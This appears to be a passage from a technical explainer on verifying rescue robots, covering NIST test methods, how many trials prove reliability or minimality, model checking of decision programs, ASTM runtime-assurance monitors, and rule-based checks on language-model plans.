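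During testing, the operator works out of sight and hearing of the robot, as in a real mission. According to the NIST slides *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, testers use expert operators and freeze the robot's configuration for the whole suite of tests. A manufacturer therefore can't remove a heavy arm for the stair test and put it back for the valve test.

The usual goal is 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. The score form in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) gives three ways to reach it: 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. A robot that is only 80 percent reliable would complete 10 in a row about 11 percent of the time. If testers continue to 20 and then 30 repetitions after a fault, the same robot would pass 19.5 percent of the time, so the rule gives 80.5 percent confidence, just above the goal.

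An 80 percent success rate on each task is a modest goal for a robot that must complete a whole mission. If a mission has five tasks, the robot succeeds at each 80 percent of the time, and failures are independent, it completes all five only about 33 percent of the time. NIST lets the organization paying for a test choose a stricter threshold.

These tests score the robot and its operator together, regardless of which one makes the decisions. This fits the definition of sufficiency, which depends on the result. A team could test the robot on the same stairs with a joystick and then with automatic driving, and compare the scores.

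Tests aimed at autonomy itself are less mature. In 2012, the Defense Science Board called for test techniques that address the particular problems of autonomy. NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) listed 39 tests, of which 20 were standards, 11 were in balloting and eight were prototypes. A test in which the robot has to avoid holes by itself was not yet a standard. Three tests covered radio range, but judging by the titles, none covered what a robot does after it loses the link.

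The suite's main gap is that it does not test how well sensors work in a real disaster. Testers vary conditions such as light and wetness one at a time, so a robot that passes in the dark and in the wet could still fail in a dark, wet basement. Teams are also meant to practice on the apparatus, and NIST writes that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody."

### How many successes are enough

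A team can work out how many missions it needs for a stricter goal. Suppose the robot has to succeed with probability p. If its true success rate were exactly p, and each mission were independent of the others, it would complete n missions in a row with probability pⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the team wants such a run to happen by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

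n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For p = 0.95, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the robot needs 59 straight successes.

| Required success rate | Straight successes for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 |
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

The same rule applies to harm. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot causes harm on no more than 1 percent of missions, a team must run 299 missions without any harm. A single success, like the one at the German chemical plant, shows at the same confidence only that the method works at least 5 percent of the time.

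Good robots often fail this test. A robot that is 97 percent reliable would complete 59 missions in a row only about one time in six. The team can allow for one failure by planning 93 missions, but it must decide this before testing starts. If it adds missions after a failure without correcting for the change, its confidence in the result will be lower than it looks.

In the car park example, a robot with obstacle avoidance and waypoint driving succeeded 92 percent of the time, and the requirement was 90 percent. A team would need roughly 1,300 missions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the robot exceeds the requirement. A designer who wants a verifiable robot therefore has a practical reason to exceed the requirement by a wider margin.

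All of these numbers depend on the missions being independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, warns that trials may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot operates continuously. If a robot makes 59 runs over the same pile of rubble in one afternoon, the runs are closer to a single test on that pile than to 59 independent tests on rubble in general.

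### Removing one function at a time

To test whether a robot's autonomy is the minimum it needs, engineers run an ablation test, in which they switch off a function and repeat the mission. They should mix the order of the runs with and without the function, so that practice or a fading battery doesn't favor either version.

The number of trials depends mainly on how much the function matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates with and without it. For the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), each version needs about

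n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. In the CSIRO experiment, 94 percent of objects were found with an operator's direction and 84 percent without it. For those rates, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1908 / 0.01, or about 150 independent trials per version. Testing two versions would therefore take about 300 missions, or 75 days at CSIRO's pace of four half-hour runs a day.

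The same gap is even harder to detect when success rates are closer to 50 percent. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per version. Most robot experiments use far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an example with 20 trials per version in which one version did 18 points better but still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one.

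A difference between two versions doesn't establish minimality, though. The team has to show that the reduced robot falls below the required rate.

Showing that a reduced robot falls short can take far fewer missions than proving sufficiency. In the car park example, the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time with waypoint driving alone, 70 percent with obstacle avoidance alone and 60 percent with neither. Showing that these rates are below 90 percent would take roughly 33, 20 and 10 missions. More missions are needed when the removed function matters only a little. If the reduced robot succeeded 88 percent of the time, the team would need about 1,500 missions to show that it fell short.

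Each extra function also adds a chance of an inconclusive result. If each of seven functions has an 80 percent chance of a clear answer, the chance of getting all seven is about 21 percent. That covers only removing one function at a time, and a full check also has to include removing combinations.

Several methods reduce the number of trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a sequential test, which lets a team check results as they come in and stop early if the difference is large. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32 percent for a test of this type. Scoring progress instead of only success or failure reduces the number more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that detecting a gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) validated a sequential test with such scores on simulated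 and real robots.

A rescue team would need pass-or-fail results for the requirement itself, even if it also scored the area searched or the time to the first detection. A function that brings the robot home, for example, may add nothing to the area searched.

Simulation can replace some real trials, but only if it predicts their results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two agree closely, and not at all when they are unrelated. Rubble is hard to simulate well, so the reduction for a rescue team will probably be nearer zero than a quarter.

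The result of an ablation test also depends on the sensing conditions. In a bright test yard, an operator may see every obstacle, and collision avoidance will look unnecessary. In smoke, the same operator may need it on every run, or the smoke may block the scanner and make the function useless.

### Checking every path through the decision software

Trials are weak evidence for confinement, because a robot that has completed 299 missions without a forbidden action might still take one on nearly 1 percent of missions. Model-checking software can give stronger evidence if the robot's program is small enough, because it follows every possible path through the program and looks for one that breaks a stated rule.

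Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to a simplified search-and-rescue robot. They divided the robot's software into a conventional control system that runs the motors and a separate program that makes the decisions. The decision program has goals, plans and "beliefs," which are statements it has stored as true, such as "this square is empty."

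The robot searches a grid for a buried person. It picks an unchecked square, drives there and repeats this until its sensors report a person or it has marked every square as empty. The researchers checked the following rule, among others:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The box means "at every moment," B means "the robot believes," the arrow means "implies," and ∨ means "or." The whole formula means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

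The model checker ran the actual decision program, not a simplified copy. Each time the program requested sensor data, the checker tried both possible results, person or no person, until it had covered every combination. No path broke the rule. The program will therefore never decide to leave for any other reason, whatever its sensors report.

This guarantee covers the robot's decision, whether or not its sensors are right. A robot with a broken camera would still obey the rule if it visited every square, marked each one empty and left without the victim.

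Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot eventually finds the person on a three-by-three grid. To do so, they had to assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, that it believes it has reached a square exactly when it is there, and that the person stays still. None of these assumptions is safe in rubble, where a camera can miss a dust-covered casualty and a robot can lose track of its position.

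For a rule closer to confinement, a car park team could check that the robot intends to enter a new level only if it believes the operator has approved. A proof would rule out a programming error that skips the approval, but not a corrupted message that the robot mistakes for approval or a motor that moves without a command.

The approach works best when the decision program is small and separate from the rest. Even then, the number of combinations to check grows quickly as engineers add squares, sensor readings and robots. But the approach is not limited to toy examples. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how the same checker was used on the decision program of a pilotless aircraft.

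### A simple controller that can take over

Some software is too complex to check this way, or comes from a supplier who won't share the code. Engineers can still limit what it does with runtime assurance, in which a simple, carefully checked controller takes over when the complex one is about to do something unsafe. The main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, so a ground robot can use the same method, but doing so doesn't certify the robot.

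The standard calls the unchecked software the complex function and gives machine learning as one example. Four checked components surround it. An input manager screens the incoming data. A safety monitor tracks the complex function, the vehicle or both. A recovery function can bring the vehicle back to safety or keep it there, and a switch selects which commands reach the vehicle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car park robot must never come within 0.5 meters of the edge of the broken deck. It drives at 0.5 meters per second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 meters to stop. It travels 0.1 meters during the reaction, so the monitor has to switch to the recovery function at least 0.9 meters from the edge. In ASTM's terms, 0.9 meters is the trigger threshold and 0.5 meters is the bound. The robot can cross the threshold in normal operation, but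 the whole arrangement has failed if it crosses the bound.

If the designer sets the threshold too cautiously, the robot keeps stopping when it doesn't need to. The standard also warns against "chattering," or frequent switching between the two controllers. The car park robot had a similar problem when it started to retrace its path at every brief radio dropout.

A person can perform the complex function. The standard's example is a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, then returns it. Safeguarded teleoperation works on the same principle.

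The guarantee holds only where both the monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM writes this as an intersection:

D(RTA) = D(RF) ∩ D(M)

D(RF) is the set of situations that at least one recovery function can handle, and D(M) is the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble. If the monitor can detect an edge only in light dust, and the robot can stop only on slopes of up to 20 degrees, nothing is guaranteed in heavy dust or on a steeper ramp. The designer has to make sure the system operates only where both the monitor and the recovery function work, but a rescue crew may not know in advance how steep or dusty a basement is.

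Aircraft and ground robots also differ in what counts as recovery. A tracked robot can usually stop, which is simpler than pulling an aircraft out of a dive, but stopping isn't safe on a slab that is giving way.

The input manager can reject a reading that is out of range or inconsistent with the others, but it can't reliably catch one that is plausible and wrong, such as a scan that shows a cracked slab as solid. Rules about permission are easier to enforce than rules about terrain. A monitor that blocks the arm until the operator and the safety officer have both approved only has to check two stored approvals, whereas a monitor that keeps the robot away from an edge has to detect the edge first.

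### When a learned policy or language model chooses

Many newer robots use a learned policy (a controller trained on examples or simulated experience) or a language model that reads instructions and picks what to do next. Counting successes works the same way for these as for any other robot, but the count applies only to the version tested. Retraining the policy or changing the language model produces a new system. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often the controller acts, or how much past data it receives, alters the system under evaluation.

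Minimality is harder to define when one network both avoids obstacles and chooses the route, because engineers can't switch off one function without affecting the other. They could train a second network without obstacle avoidance, but it might also choose routes differently. Engineers can then define the minimum only in terms of whole modules, and nobody can tell whether a module does more than the task requires.

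A model checker can't verify confinement in a large network by following every path through it, as it did with the grid-search program. Engineers can instead restrict the network's options and check its choices before the robot acts on them.

Maletić, Peti and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations*, restricted what the language model could decide. Their drone sends the model a list of detected objects and their positions. Given an instruction such as "I can't find my computer mouse," the model names the object most likely to be near the target. Ordinary planning software then plans a path, checks it against a map and flies the drone in a circle around the object. A bad choice by the model therefore wastes time but shouldn't cause a crash, provided the map is right. This kind of search could make use of the colleague's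 tip that the attendant takes breaks by the lift.

The drone found its target on all 60 simulated flights, while a back-and-forth sweep succeeded on 65 to 95 percent, depending on the object. Sixty straight successes just pass the test for 95 percent reliability, but only for three objects in one simulated space of 10 by 10 meters. The language model may not account for all of the improvement, because the drone also circled objects and the sweep did not, and circling helps a camera see behind obstructions. A fair ablation would keep the circling but pick the objects at random.

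The paper reports one hardware demonstration, with a tiny drone in an arena that the team had already mapped. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position, and the drone sent its pictures to another computer over Wi-Fi, but none of these aids is available in a collapsed basement.

Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, added a simpler safeguard to a learned planner. The planner decides which places a drone visits and where it meets a ground robot to recharge. If the drone falls behind schedule, written rules shorten the route, pick another meeting point or, as a last resort, order a landing.

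The team simulated flights with and without the safeguard, including wind, GPS errors and a drone that flew slower than planned. Among flights planned close to the 90-second limit, 83 percent exceeded it without the safeguard and 20 percent with it. That is a large improvement, but if the limit were a bound in ASTM's sense, the safeguard would still have failed on a fifth of those flights.

The team also flew the system outdoors over flat grass, with mannequins, cones and smoke as a mock disaster. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, flagged hazards but did not steer. A person landed the drone on the ground robot by hand. The outdoor trial shows the parts can work together on real machines, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

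Other rescue work has been tested only in software. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) used a language model to turn spoken-style instructions into roles for a team of drones and ground robots. In simulation, the team rescued 20 to 30 percent more victims, and removing either the language component or the robots' shared workspace hurt performance. This shows that the components were useful, but not that the team would have failed a stated requirement without them. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, 2026) used a vision-language model to coordinate people and drones, also in software.

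Such results are hard to combine. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and found the research largely exploratory, with widely varying setups and measures.

### Checking what a language model proposes

Several groups check a language model's plan against formal rules before or while the robot carries it out. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method that turns robot programs written by a language model into small state machines and model-checks them. Another system, the Safety Chip, removes any proposed action that would break a rule. These checks restore some of the certainty of the grid-search proof because the checker can examine a short plan without analyzing the network that produced it.

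Someone still has to write the rules, and a language model could translate them from plain English into a formal version. The review cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether they had the right meaning remained unresolved. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that if the translation is wrong, the planner will faithfully carry out the wrong task. For example, "Stay off the damaged deck" might become a rule about level 3 when the damage has spread to level 2. For a short list of rules that rarely change, a person can write and review the formal version, which avoids most of this problem.

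The rules also need to connect to what the robot sees. *From Language to Logic* (2026) notes that existing methods typically define their rules over fixed, labeled regions rather than over what a camera shows. Engineers can label the regions of a warehouse in advance, but after a collapse the robot has to identify for itself which part of the image is "damaged deck," and the proof assumes that this identification is correct.

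*EvoPlan* (2026) checks rules against measurements of the robot and its surroundings, and its team deployed it on a single wheeled robot. Measurements can expose a plan that goes wrong in practice, though they are only as reliable as the sensors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a study of software agents in which blocking unsafe actions could also stop the agent from finishing its task, so a team that adds a safeguard has to test again whether the chosen level of autonomy is sufficient.

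*RoboQuest* (2026) tested six leading AI models on tasks that required searching and inspecting. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8 percent of episodes. The models carried out individual skills in 72 to 81 percent of attempts, and most failures came from ending the exploration before checking the whole scene. This weakness matters a great deal in rescue, and a simple rule might help with it.

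The rule that Dennis and colleagues verified in 2013 covers the decision to end a search. A small verified program could enforce it by refusing a language model's request to end the search until the robot had either reported a person or visited every reachable area. The program would also need a reliable record of what the camera had covered. Nobody in these studies tested that combination on a rescue robot.
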